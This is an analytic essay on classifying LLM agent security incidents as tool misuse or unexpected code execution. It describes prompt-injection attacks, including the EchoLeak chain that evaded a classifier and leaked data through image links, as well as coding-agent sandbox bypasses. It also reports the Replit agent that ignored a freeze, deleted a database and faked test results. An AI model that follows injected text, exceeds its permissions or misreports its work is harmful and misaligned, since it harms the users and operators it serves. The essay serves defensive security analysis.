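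A workable reading is to ask whose text the operator had decided to let run, and where. The school decided to let students' code run in the marking sandbox. The company with the shell agent decided to let commands for its employees' tasks run on its machine, but it never decided to let commands from strangers' emails run there. The whole-command variant of CWE-78 relies on the same distinction, since the programmer means to accept commands, but not from untrusted parties.

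There may be little evidence of what an operator agreed to. Few operators write it down, and after an incident they have an incentive to say they would never have allowed what happened. Configuration files and product documentation help. A user's click on an approval prompt is weaker evidence, because the user may not have understood what the command would do.

### Which repair would have worked

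Under the repair test, an incident is unexpected code execution if isolating the runtime would have stopped the harm, and tool misuse if narrowing the tool's permissions would have stopped it. This is appealing because routing reports by label then gets them to the people who can fix the problem.

Unfortunately, narrowing permissions and tightening the sandbox often both work. Removing run_shell from an assistant that only summarises mail is a clear case of narrowing permissions, and it would have prevented the shell agent's leak. Cutting off network access on the machine where the mail agent runs would have prevented the mail agent's leak, although no interpreter was involved. The answer also depends on how each company configures its sandbox, so two companies could label the same event differently.

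In other cases, removing the interpreter, such as a shell, from the execution path is a better repair than isolating execution or taking away a permission. For OS command injection, MITRE rates the effectiveness of a sandbox as "Limited" because it might only reduce the scope of an attack. MITRE recommends using library calls instead of external programs where possible, or passing a command's arguments as separate items instead of building one string for a shell to parse.

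### A procedure in four steps

The following procedure combines the tests. It is not an OWASP rule, but it fits the reading of ASI05 that covers any incident in which unintended code ran.

1. Start from the harm and work back to the last component that handled the attacker's text, or text that the model derived from it.
2. Ask whether that component ran the text as a program. If it didn't, the label is tool misuse.
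3. If it did, ask whether the operator had agreed that text from this source could run there. If so, the label is tool misuse, and if not, it is unexpected code execution.
4. Record this primary label together with the path.

The tool-type test doesn't appear. The root cause and the repair are worth recording, but in fields separate from the label, because neither determines it.

The term "last component" needs two conventions. First, an interpreter and all the programs it starts count as one component. Otherwise, the shell agent's leak would trace back only to the mail program, which received an address and a file, and not to the shell. Second, servers and networks that only carry the result onward, such as the company's mail server, don't count.

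Step 2 requires judgement for query languages, because a database engine runs the queries it receives. The decision can rest on what a query is able to do. If queries can only read or change data that the database account has access to, it is reasonable to treat the engine as part of a tool with a fixed job. If a query can also start operating-system programs, the engine is as open-ended as a shell. A stricter rule that counts every query as a program is defensible, but it would turn much ordinary data theft into code execution.

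Step 3 puts agreed code under tool misuse because the operator has already accepted that the code can do anything the sandbox allows, so the harm comes from what the operator put within its reach. The operator agreed to where the code runs as well as where it comes from. If a student's program escapes from the marking sandbox and runs on the school's server, the label is unexpected code execution, because the operator never agreed to run it there.

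For a vulnerability that nobody has exploited yet, the question in step 2 is whether the component could run the text as a program.

Step 1 also assumes that the attacker's text caused the tool call, which can be hard to prove. A model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, so a single rerun without that text isn't conclusive. MITRE advises people who test for prompt injection to repeat each test case several times, and an investigator should do the same.

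### One agent with four tools

A hypothetical bookkeeping assistant reads a company's mail and has four tools. Its send_email tool can send messages to any address. Its query_db tool passes SQL written by the model to the invoice database, through an account that can change the invoice tables and do nothing else. Its write_file tool can save text anywhere in a shared folder, which includes some scripts a nightly job runs. Its run_shell tool runs commands on the company's server.

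A stranger's email contains an injected instruction, and the model follows it. The table covers four versions of this incident, one for each tool. With send_email, the agent sends the price list to the stranger. With query_db, it deletes the unpaid invoices. With write_file, it adds a line to one of the scripts, and the nightly job runs that line. With run_shell, it runs a command that uploads the customer list to an outside server. In the table, "misuse" means tool misuse and "execution" means unexpected code execution.

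| Test | send_email | query_db | write_file | run_shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool type | misuse | misuse | misuse | execution |
| Outcome | misuse | disputed (a query ran) | execution | execution |
| Root cause | misuse (no check on the recipient) | execution (command injection) | misuse (no limit on the folder) | execution (CWE-78) |
| Expectation | misuse | disputed | execution | disputed |
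| Repair | misuse (restrict recipients) | misuse (restrict the account) | either | either |
| Four-step procedure | misuse | misuse | execution | execution |

The tests agree completely only on send_email. For run_shell, the expectation test is in dispute because the operator agreed to shell commands in general. Under the procedure, the command's source settles the dispute, because the operator had never agreed to run commands for strangers.

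The query_db incident is the hardest of the four to label. The procedure labels it tool misuse because the attacker could only change the invoice tables, but someone who goes by the root cause could reasonably call it command injection, since an attacker influenced a query and the database engine ran it. If an administrator later turned on a database feature that starts operating-system programs and gave this account the right to use it, the same email and the same deletion would count as unexpected code execution, even though nobody had changed the agent. This result is slightly uncomfortable, but it is right if the label is supposed to help a reviewer decide where to look, because the reviewer could no longer work out what the next email could do from the list of tables alone.

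With write_file, the label depends on when the incident is classified. In the afternoon, the last component to handle the stranger's text is write_file, which stored it as data, so an incident report written then should use the label tool misuse and flag the script. By the next morning, the interpreter that runs the nightly scripts has executed the line. The company agreed to run scripts written by its own staff, not a stranger, so the label changes to unexpected code execution. The tool-type test would miss this change, and the root-cause test would identify the fault in write_file without showing that the attacker had reached the server.

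A complete record of the write_file incident would list unexpected code execution as the primary label and an injected email as the entry point. The path would run from the email through the model, write_file and the script to the nightly job. The weakness would be that write_file could change files that another program runs.

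## Shell and code-running tools

The operator of a shell tool expects it to run commands, so "unexpected" must mean more than that code ran. An execution can differ from what the operator agreed to in who chose the command, what it did, where it started, and whether it stayed there. Under the four-step procedure, execution is unexpected if the operator did not agree to the command's source or to where it ran. An unwelcome effect alone does not make it unexpected, because commands the operator agreed to can also go wrong, and counting every such mistake would make the category include most of what agents get wrong with a shell.

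### An attacker's program

An injected instruction in a stranger's email leads the bookkeeping assistant to call run_shell with a command that starts a program the stranger supplied. The program copies the customer list.

The last component the stranger influenced is the shell, together with the program it started. Because it ran the text as a program, and the company had agreed to run commands only for its own staff, the label is unexpected code execution. However, OWASP's taxonomy classifies a nearly identical scenario as tool misuse.

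Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research group, got two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to run a planted program on the user's machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, they planted instructions in an open-source library and asked the agents to review it. Both agents were default installations in a mode where the harness runs commands it classifies as safe without human approval.

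A user who turns on such a mode agrees only to skip the prompts for harmless commands. If the harness wrongly classifies a command as harmless, the user hasn't agreed to run it. The classification of the incident also depends on the task, which was to review the library. If the user had asked the agent to run the library's tests, they would have accepted the library's code on that machine, and the procedure would classify the same program and the same damage as tool misuse. This result is awkward, but a developer who ran the tests by hand would have suffered the same harm, so the incident would mainly be a supply chain attack.

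Khlaaf and Milanov noted that their report fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. A vendor's decision about what to accept as a vulnerability doesn't change what ran on the machine, so it shouldn't affect the label.

NVIDIA recommends running agents in virtual machines with limited outbound network access, and either turning off automatic execution or restricting the agent to a list of allowed commands. Isolation is the more dependable measure, because researchers have evaded both command filters and automatic approval. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the real fault is a setup that combines untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, guarded only by a safety classifier. He added that more capable models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the planted material and ran the program anyway, which is a reason not to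 rely on better models to fix the problem.

### A permitted command that sends a file out

Now suppose the stranger has no program of their own. The injected instruction leads the model to write a command that sends the customer list to an outside address, using a mail program that is already on the server and that the assistant uses every day.

One can read this as code execution, because a shell ran a line of text that resulted from the stranger's actions.

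One can also read it as tool misuse, because no new code reached the server. A program the company had installed did its normal job with the wrong file and address, just as send_email would have done, and the harm is a data leak. Someone who reads "code execution" in the incident report may waste a day looking for malware.

The right reading depends on what else the tool would have accepted. If run_shell passes any line to the shell, the code-execution reading is right, because the stranger could have started another program, as with the shell agent's price list. If the harness instead starts the mail program itself, with the recipient and the file as separate arguments and no shell in between, the tool works like send_email. The label is then tool misuse, provided that none of the mail program's options can start another program.

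Many systems fall between these extremes, because the harness checks the line against a list of permitted commands and then passes it to a shell. If the check limits an attacker to a few fixed actions, tool misuse is the better label. But the shell still parses the whole line, so an investigator should choose code execution unless someone can show that the check would have blocked all other actions.

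The security company Aikido found this kind of leak in automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. An agent reads a public bug report, follows an instruction in it and, in Aikido's example, uses an ordinary command for editing bug reports. This can leak any passwords or access tokens the workflow holds. It looks like tool misuse if editing is all the agent can do, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*, these agents often have permission to run shell commands too. Aikido's tests found the risk at at least five Fortune 500 companies, and the right label for an attack could easily differ between two of them, depending on what their agents are allowed to do.

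A stolen key doesn't show whether an incident was tool misuse or unexpected code execution. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan stole keys and tokens through the three companies' GitHub agents. All three paid him, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so anyone classifying these incidents has no official record of how the keys and tokens were stolen.

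### A deletion with no attacker

An employee asks the bookkeeping assistant to delete last year's temporary files. The model writes a command with too broad a path, and when the shell runs it, the command deletes the invoices too. A coding assistant made roughly this mistake when it deleted a developer's D: drive instead of a project's cache.

The procedure starts by tracing the attacker's text. There is none here, so the natural substitute is the employee's request, which the model was carrying out. The shell ran a command derived from that request, but the company had agreed to run commands for its employees on that server, so the label is tool misuse.

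Execution can be unexpected without an adversary, for example when an agent that should only draft a script runs it. Velida's paraphrase of ASI05 suggests this too, since it covers "unexpected or adversarial" execution. In the deletion case, nobody expected the files to be deleted, but the company did expect the agent to run a command, and the agent ran a bad one. An agent with a delete_file tool could have made the same mistake with the same broad path, and the fixes would be much the same: backups, a confirmation step before large deletions, and an account that can't delete invoices.

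The accident fits ASI02 but not T2, which requires an attacker. The incident record should state under "entry point" that there was no attacker. Otherwise, a researcher counting attacks will include some accidents.

### Code outside the sandbox

When a code-running tool is sandboxed, the operator agrees only to code running inside the sandbox. For example, an October 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation describes a code execution tool that runs in a container with no access to the internet or the host system, and with access to files from one workspace only. An operator who turns this tool on has accepted that quite strange code may run inside the container, but not that any code may run on the host.

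If a program written by the model exploits a flaw in the container and starts running on the host, that is unexpected code execution, even if the model wrote the program at an employee's request. The student's program that escaped from the marking sandbox belongs in the same category.

People also say "escape" when the code was never inside the sandbox. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* describes a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that allowed "pre-sandbox host-level code execution". An attacker could supply a configuration file that made the program run commands during sandbox setup. The security company Novee, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), reported that the commands ran directly on the host before the sandbox had started. Nothing escaped the sandbox, but this is still unexpected code execution because the commands ran on the host.

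Pillar Security found another route in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* explains that the agent stays in its sandbox and writes a file, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs. Google lowered the severity of the two reports about its products, perhaps because the sandbox had worked as designed, but the attacker's code still ran where the operator had tried to prevent it from running.

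An agent can also cross the boundary without running any code. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the security company Wiz found malicious code repositories could lead six coding assistants to act outside the folder they were supposed to stay in. Wiz warned that attackers could gain remote control of a developer's machine this way, and Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it. If such an agent only overwrites a document outside its folder, no unintended code has run. OWASP's T3, privilege compromise, fits this case better than tool misuse, because the agent has gone beyond its permissions. If a program then runs the file that the agent changed, the label becomes unexpected code execution.

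If the operator gave the sandbox network access and the agent leaks a file by uploading it from inside, the code still hasn't left the sandbox. The investigator then has to judge the case by whose instruction led to the upload, as with the mail program.

### Agents that act by writing code

Some agents write a short program that carries out several actions at once, instead of making a separate tool call for each action. Microsoft offers this pattern, called CodeAct, in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The model calls a single tool, execute_code, and the program inside that call can use the developer's other tools through a function named call_tool. Using tools from within a program is commonly called "programmatic tool calling".

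CodeAct's appeal is speed. If the mail agent answered forty invoice questions with ordinary tool calls, the model might have to write a new call for each reply. With CodeAct, it writes one program that loops over the messages, picks out the questions and calls send_email for each. A sandboxed interpreter runs the program. Whenever it reaches a call_tool line, the arguments go to the host process, which sends the message using the same send_email code as before.

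The tool-type test gives the wrong answer for such an agent. Every email now passes through an interpreter, and execute_code is the only tool the model calls, so the test labels every incident as code execution. Anthropic's code execution tool causes a similar but smaller problem because it combines shell commands with file editing. The test would count a wrong port number in a configuration file as an incident with a code-running tool.

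Three incidents with a CodeAct version of the mail agent show how the other tests apply here. The sandbox has no network connection in the first two.

- **Wrong address:** a stranger puts a misleading reply address in a message, and the program copies it, so an answer goes to the wrong person.
- **Added call:** an injected instruction leads the model to add a line that emails the price list through send_email.
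- **Direct upload:** the developer has given the sandbox a network connection and the documents folder, and an injected instruction leads the model to write code that uploads the folder without using any of the developer's tools.

| Test | Wrong address | Added call | Direct upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool type | execution | execution | execution |
| Outcome | misuse | execution | execution |
| Expectation | misuse | disputed | disputed |
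| Four-step procedure | misuse | misuse | execution |

Under the outcome test, the wrong address counts as tool misuse, because a stranger who supplies only an address can't choose what the code does. The added call counts as code execution if the test is read strictly, because a stranger who gets a line added can choose what the code does, at least within the sandbox. The result of the expectation test is disputed for both injected instructions, as it was for run_shell.

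The procedure classifies the added call as tool misuse because the last component to handle the text was send_email, which treated the recipient and body it received as data. The interpreter and send_email count as separate components because Microsoft states that tools reached through call_tool run in the host process.

Sending the same price list to the same stranger through an ordinary tool call is tool misuse, and it would be odd for the label to change because a developer switched to CodeAct to save time. The label is also practical because, as long as the sandbox holds, a reviewer can still find out what an attacker could do outside it by reading the list of tools the program can call. The direct upload is different because its limits depend on the sandbox's network and file settings.

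The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the sandbox holds. A stranger who can add a send_email line can also add lines that attack the sandbox, which isn't possible with ordinary tool calls. So the record of the added call should include execute_code in the path, even though the call is labeled tool misuse.

CodeAct also makes it harder to have a person approve individual actions. The original mail agent could have asked a person before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. In Microsoft's framework, approval currently covers the whole execute_code run, so a user sees one request for a program that may send forty emails. Microsoft advises developers to keep an action as a direct tool if it needs its own approval, and sending email outside the company is a good candidate.

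### Novee's findings on three coding agents

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. The attacks had similar entry points but different consequences. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that an attacker needed only to post one GitHub issue, a public bug report or request. Each vendor had an agent that automatically read such issues in its own code repository. The agents ran on temporary machines that held credentials, and Meged attacked them in their default configurations.

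| Finding | Consequence | Response | Label under the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, issue workflow | Code execution, file access and theft of credentials | Several patches | Unexpected code execution |
| Claude Code, WebFetch | Data leak | Fixed in version 2.1.163 | Tool misuse |
| Gemini CLI | Any shell command could run; theft of credentials | Fixed in version 0.39.1 | Unexpected code execution |
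| Codex | Altered instructions for a later run | Separate workflow stages, and a warning in the documentation | Tool misuse, unless the later run executes the attacker's code |

Mynavi News reports three flaws in Claude Code and one in each of the other products. The Claude Code attack that led to code execution is an example of the attacker's-program variant. An instruction injected into an issue led to code running on the temporary machine, which gave Meged access to files and to GitHub and Anthropic credentials.

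Meged describes a case closer to the mail program in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). A harness approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default. He argues that neither decision is wrong on its own, but together they leak secrets. The publishing step handles only the command's output, so tracing the attacker's text leads back to the shell. The label then depends, as before, on whether the attacker was limited to a few fixed commands. But the easiest fix may be to stop publishing the output, which doesn't involve the shell or the sandbox.

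A later Claude Code flaw involved WebFetch, the agent's tool for reading web pages, rather than a shell. WebFetch could visit any page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without asking the user. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker could use injected text to make the agent request files from the attacker's area of the site, and the pattern of requests could leak data. WebFetch was working normally within the agent's existing permissions, which almost exactly matches OWASP's definition of tool misuse. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* also lists information disclosure as the main impact.

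The entry scores this flaw 6.0 out of 10 under CVSS version 4, the standard severity score, and lists its weaknesses as an overly permissive allowlist, information exposure and a covert channel. Red Hat instead classifies it as incorrect authorization, with a draft score of 5.3 under version 3.1. None of these weaknesses involves running code, but Underhill's overview pairs the CVE number with remote code execution because it has one row for each vendor. Anyone who labels the CVE from that row will choose the wrong category.

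The Gemini CLI case includes written evidence of what the operator had agreed to, which most incidents lack. Google recommends that workflows handling strangers' issues allow only a short list of shell commands. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory, explains that the program ignored this list when it ran in a mode that approves tool calls automatically. An operator who had allowed only echo, a command that prints text, had in effect allowed every command. That operator's configuration file lists a single command, so the expectation test cannot be read broadly here to mean that an operator who provides a shell has agreed to everything.

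The same advisory covers the flaw that let commands run before the sandbox started. It lists a CVSS score of 10.0 and four CWE numbers, including the one for OS command injection (CWE-78). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers only that flaw and scores it 10.0 under CVSS version 4 but 7.8 under version 3. The main demonstrated harm was credential theft, as with Claude Code. Mynavi News adds that an attacker could have used a stolen token to alter Gemini CLI's code and so reach its users.

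Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI enforces the list of commands and no longer trusts a project folder automatically when running unattended. Operators now have to declare the folder trusted. This should make later incidents easier to classify, although an operator who copies the setting without reading Google's guidance will have formally authorized more than they intended. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI and left a later plugin flaw unpatched, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

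The Codex attack used one run of the agent to change what a later run would do. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran the agent more than once in the same workspace, and an attacker could get one run to write AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the next run trusted. The second run followed the text as an instruction, but this didn't execute the text as a program, because a model isn't an interpreter in the sense used here. The incident would be tool misuse if the second run then only closed the wrong issue, and unexpected code execution if it started the attacker's program through a shell.

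According to Underhill, OpenAI's fix was to separate the stages in its own repository and document the file as untrusted input. Other organisations still have to fix their own workflows. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations across the three products in more than 100 public repositories.

Meged says that in every case "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism", and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness decided what to trust. He also found that each of Anthropic's patches closed one hole but gave him a clue about where to look next. *Takedown* (2025), a security analysis of coding agents, helps explain why separate patches might not be enough. It criticises earlier studies for treating prompt injection, tool misuse and flaws in individual tools separately, which makes it hard to see how they combine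 into a complete attack. A single label has the same limitation. For Meged's attacks, a maintainer would need the recorded path to see which of several harness decisions to change.

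## Email, API and database tools

An agent without a shell can still do harm, but only through the ordinary functions of its tools. An attacker can get a wrong value into a tool call, combine calls that are harmless on their own, or use rights that the agent has but the attacker lacks. In the clearest cases, every permission is valid and no interpreter is involved.

### A wrong argument

OWASP's booking agent, which reserves 500 seats instead of one, is the simplest case. Suppose its tool, reserve_seats, takes a flight number and a quantity. The attacker works out how the agent fills in these arguments, then phrases a request so that the model enters 500 as the quantity. The harness checks that the agent may use reserve_seats and that the quantity is a whole number. The call passes both checks, and the booking system takes 500 seats off sale.

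The agent had valid permission to reserve any number of seats. The booking violated the intention that each reservation should match what a real customer wants, which nobody had written down in a form the harness could check. A maximum of nine seats per call would block this booking, but the attacker could get the same seats with 56 smaller bookings, so the total per customer or session also needs a limit.

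The number is treated only as data throughout, so this is not code execution. The tool call alone doesn't even show whether anyone attacked the system. An honest customer might ask for a seat on the 5:00 flight, and the model might misread the time as a quantity. The harness would log the same call, so an investigator would need the conversation to tell an attack from a mistake.

A wrong value can cause harm even if the agent never passes it to a tool. In a scenario OWASP lists under T15, Human Manipulation, an injected instruction leads a business assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user makes the transfer. If the assistant had passed the same account number to a payment tool, the attack would be classified as tool misuse.

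### Permitted calls in a harmful order

In an OWASP example, a customer service agent can look up customer records and send email. An attacker gets it to look up the most valuable customers and email the results outside the company. The harness checks the two calls separately and allows both, because the agent has permission to read any customer's record and email any address. Together, the calls violate the intention that a record go only to the customer it describes or to the company's own staff.

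Reviewing the tools one at a time would miss this leak, because neither tool can cause it alone. The lookup tool sends nothing outside the company, and without it, the email tool can't send records that the agent has never read. Ten tools make 90 ordered pairs of different tools, before counting longer chains.

Tracking the data is easier than listing the pairs. Once a session has read customer records, the harness could allow email only to staff and to the addresses in those records. This would block some legitimate work, such as forwarding a complaint to an outside repair firm, so someone would have to approve exceptions. The same rule would help with OWASP's POP3 scenario if the email agent there used a fixed mail tool.

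### Rights that the requester lacks

OWASP's taxonomy describes the confused deputy as an agent that is allowed to run database queries but doesn't check who is asking. Suppose a company assistant answers employees' questions from a database, using its own account, which can read every table. A salesperson asks for the finance director's salary. The model writes a query, the harness confirms that the agent is allowed to use the query tool, and the database confirms that the agent's account is allowed to read the payroll table.

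Both checks were correct about the agent, but no component checked the salesperson. The agent had valid permission to read payroll data, but answering the salesperson violated the intention that employees see only their own pay. The salesperson got the data by asking a plain question, without prompt injection.

OWASP recommends checking whether the person who submits a prompt is authorized to perform the action. A simple way to do this is to run each query with the requester's own database rights, so that the database blocks anything the requester couldn't do directly. This works less well when the instruction comes from a stranger's email, because the agent is then working for the employee who opened the mailbox, and that employee has the rights the stranger wants to use.

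### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that one email from outside a company could make Copilot leak internal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from public material, without reproducing it.

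Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mail and documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The researchers wrote a long email that covered many common office topics, so that the search would select it often. They addressed the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. When an employee later asked about one of those topics, the search added the email to the prompt along with the company's material. The model followed the instructions and wrote the most sensitive information from the prompt into a web address on the attacker's server.

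The address still had to leave the company. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, and Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers. But the filter missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown, the plain-text notation Copilot used for formatting. The user would have had to click a link, so the researchers had the model include an image instead, which browsers request as soon as they display the page.

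Copilot's page had one more defence, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load content. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one of its services would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then sent the attacker's server a request with the secret in its address. The researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee had asked Copilot a question but hadn't clicked on anything.

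The attack didn't require the attacker's code to run on the employee's machine or on Microsoft's servers. Every web request includes its address, so a secret written into the address is sent with the request. The browser loaded the address as an image, and Ravia notes that a browser expecting an image won't execute code it receives instead. The Teams service fetched the address using Microsoft's own code. Only the model treated the attacker's text as an instruction, and the model isn't an interpreter. Under the four-step procedure, the attack is therefore tool misuse.

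That label fits only if "tool" is read broadly. Copilot's search tool worked as designed, but the data left through the answer, when there was no tool call left for a permission gate to check. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, which may be a better description because it concerns the change in the agent's objective, however the data leaves.

EchoLeak also combines two of the mechanisms above. Copilot was permitted to read internal files and write an answer, but these steps leak data when the answer contains an image that sends the data out as it loads. Copilot was also a confused deputy, because it used its own privileges on behalf of the email. Ravia compares it to a Unix program that runs with high privileges even when a user with low privileges starts it. Simon Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that has private data,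 exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot seemed to lack a way to send data out until the researchers found one in how the page loaded images.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. It found no affected customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's record, which describes the flaw as "Ai command injection". The flaw did not involve a shell, although the label suggests one if taken literally.

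The CWE number has the same problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the original choice, CWE-77 (command injection). The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CWE-74, the general entry for injection, replaced it on February 20, 2026. CWE-74 is better because it doesn't suggest that a command ran, but the description kept its old wording. Microsoft also kept using CWE-77 for similar leaks. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a June advisory about a different Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, lists CWE-77 with information disclosure as the impact. This is defensible, because MITRE suggests CWE-77 for most prompt injection, but it makes "command injection" in an advisory about an AI product poor evidence that anything executed.

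The severity score is also poor evidence of code execution, since a leak can evidently be rated critical without it. Under CVSS version 3.1, Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which is in the critical range, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores reflect a remote attacker with no privileges and a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and an effect beyond the vulnerable component.

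### Unit 42's investment assistant

Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a wider range of tools in 2025. It built an investment assistant from three agents. The first talks to customers and hands out tasks, the second finds financial news with a search engine and a web reader, and the third manages portfolios with a database tool, a stock price tool and a code interpreter that draws charts in Python. Unit 42 built the assistant twice with the same instructions, models and tools, once using CrewAI and once using AutoGen, which are both open-source toolkits for agents.

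Unit 42 then ran nine attacks on both versions, each in a new session. Three extract information about the assistant, such as its instructions and tool schemas. The other six abuse a tool, and Unit 42 tags them all as tool misuse. It also tags the two that use the code interpreter as unexpected code execution.

| Attack | Tool abused | Unit 42's tags | Four-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page on the company's internal network | Web reader | misuse | misuse |
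| Steal credentials from a shared folder | Code interpreter | misuse and execution | execution |
| Steal a cloud access token | Code interpreter | misuse and execution | execution |
| Copy other customers' transactions by SQL injection | Database tool | misuse | misuse |
| Read another customer's transaction by its number | Database tool | misuse | misuse |
| Send a customer's conversation to an outside site | Web reader | misuse | misuse |

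Under the procedure, the interpreter attacks count as unexpected code execution because the operator had agreed to run Python that the model wrote for charts, but not code that customers dictated. An operator who openly offered customers a Python sandbox would have agreed to run their code too, so stealing a file from the sandbox's shared folder would be tool misuse.

The token attack illustrates what an interpreter adds. The cloud service gives out the token only if the web request includes a special header, which is an extra line sent with the request. Python code can add any header, but a web reader that accepts only an address presumably can't, even if it can reach the same server.

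In conversation theft, a malicious web page contains instructions for the assistant to open another address and include a summary of the conversation in it. As in EchoLeak, the data leaves inside an address, but here the model has to call the web reader to send it, so a permission gate could inspect the address and stop the call.

Unit 42 concludes that most of the weaknesses come from insecure design, configuration and tools, and that neither toolkit is vulnerable in itself. This seems right, although two versions with the same instructions, models and tools would probably share weaknesses too. Unit 42 gives no success rates, so the tests show which attacks are possible but not how often they would work. In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker is a customer typing into the assistant, so a company that worries only about hostile emails and web pages would overlook most of them.

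### Queries, formulas and page scripts

Unit 42's database attacks count as tool misuse under the procedure as long as queries can only read or change data, because the database engine is then part of a tool with a fixed job. This is true even though SQL can express elaborate computations.

The bookkeeping assistant's query_db tool accepts whole queries, so the query that deleted the unpaid invoices wasn't SQL injection, and escaping special characters wouldn't have stopped it. The company could have prevented the deletion by giving the tool's database account read-only access, or permission to add invoices but not delete them.

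SQL injection requires a tool that inserts an argument from the model into a query the tool builds. Unit 42's assistant had this flaw in its tool for showing a customer's transactions. An argument containing SQL made the developer's query return other customers' rows. The attack requested only 20 rows at a time to stay within the model's output limit. The operator had agreed to a query about one customer, but the database account could read the whole table. The damage was still limited by that account's rights. The label remains tool misuse, and the fix is to send the argument separately from the query.

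That fix would not stop the attack that uses a transaction number. In that attack, a customer asks for someone else's transaction, and the tool returns it because it doesn't check who owns it. Unit 42 notes that such an argument shows no sign of being malicious, which makes the attack hard to detect. Both attacks can expose the same record and have the same label, but stopping this one requires an ownership check instead of a safer query.

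Some databases can also run operating-system commands. Microsoft SQL Server has a procedure for this, xp_cmdshell, which is off by default. PostgreSQL can exchange data with an outside program if the account has a special right. A query that uses either feature to run an attacker's command is unexpected code execution, whether the model wrote the whole query or the attacker injected part of it through an argument. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the database has such a feature turned on and whether the agent's account can use it.

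Spreadsheet formulas work much the same way. If an agent copies a supplier's name from an invoice into a cell and the name begins with an equals sign, the spreadsheet program may evaluate it as a formula. A formula that only changes a total, or leaks a neighbouring cell's contents by putting them into a web address, is tool misuse. Older versions of Excel also let a formula start another program after a warning, which would be unexpected code execution. As with other files an agent writes, often nothing happens until someone opens the spreadsheet.

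Scripts in a web page are harder to classify. JavaScript is a general programming language, but the browser normally keeps a page's script from starting programs on the machine. The script can still read what the user sees on the page and act in the user's name, much as the site's own code can. If an agent's output causes an attacker's script to run in the page, unexpected code execution is the better label, because a reviewer can't work out the possible effects from the agent's list of tools. The record should also show that the code ran in the browser, since a reader who thinks ASI05 requires the compromise of a host or container would disagree with the label.

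EchoLeak would have involved unexpected code execution if Copilot's page had run a script from the model's answer. Reddy and Gujral recommend a content security policy that blocks all scripts in model output. Blocking scripts would not have stopped the actual leak, which used an image and no script.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, an online software development company, deleted a user's live production database. According to Adversa AI, the database held records for more than 1,200 executives and 1,196 companies, and the user had told the agent to freeze all changes. The agent's output acknowledged the freeze and later attributed the deletion to panic. Because that explanation is also model output, it can't be taken as evidence of the cause. OWASP adds that the agent had created a fake database and produced false test results that hid the failure.

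No account of the incident describes an attacker. The agent technically had permission to delete the database, but the user intended that nothing should change. The freeze existed only as a sentence in the conversation, which the model could ignore, whereas a database account without delete rights would have blocked the deletion. OWASP blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools running outside a sandbox and unvalidated prompts.

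The label depends a little on how the agent deleted the data, which neither OWASP nor Adversa AI specifies. If it sent a query, the incident is tool misuse. If it ran a script or shell command, tool misuse is still the more natural label, as it was for the bookkeeping assistant's accidental deletion. But if the user had forbidden the agent to run anything on the production system, there would be a good argument for calling it unexpected code execution.

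Adversa AI classifies the Replit deletion as ASI02. In *When AI Agents Turn Destructive*, Wise gives the same classification to a similar case, in which a coding agent in the editor Cursor took nine seconds to delete a company's production database and the backups stored with it. The company was PocketOS. Wise writes that this kind of harm needs neither stolen credentials nor malicious code. T2 in OWASP's older taxonomy requires an attacker, so such harm fits better under T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, whose short definition includes agents that misinterpret their goals "without direct malicious input". OWASP put the Replit deletion under supply chain attacks, although its own account of the incident includes no compromised component.

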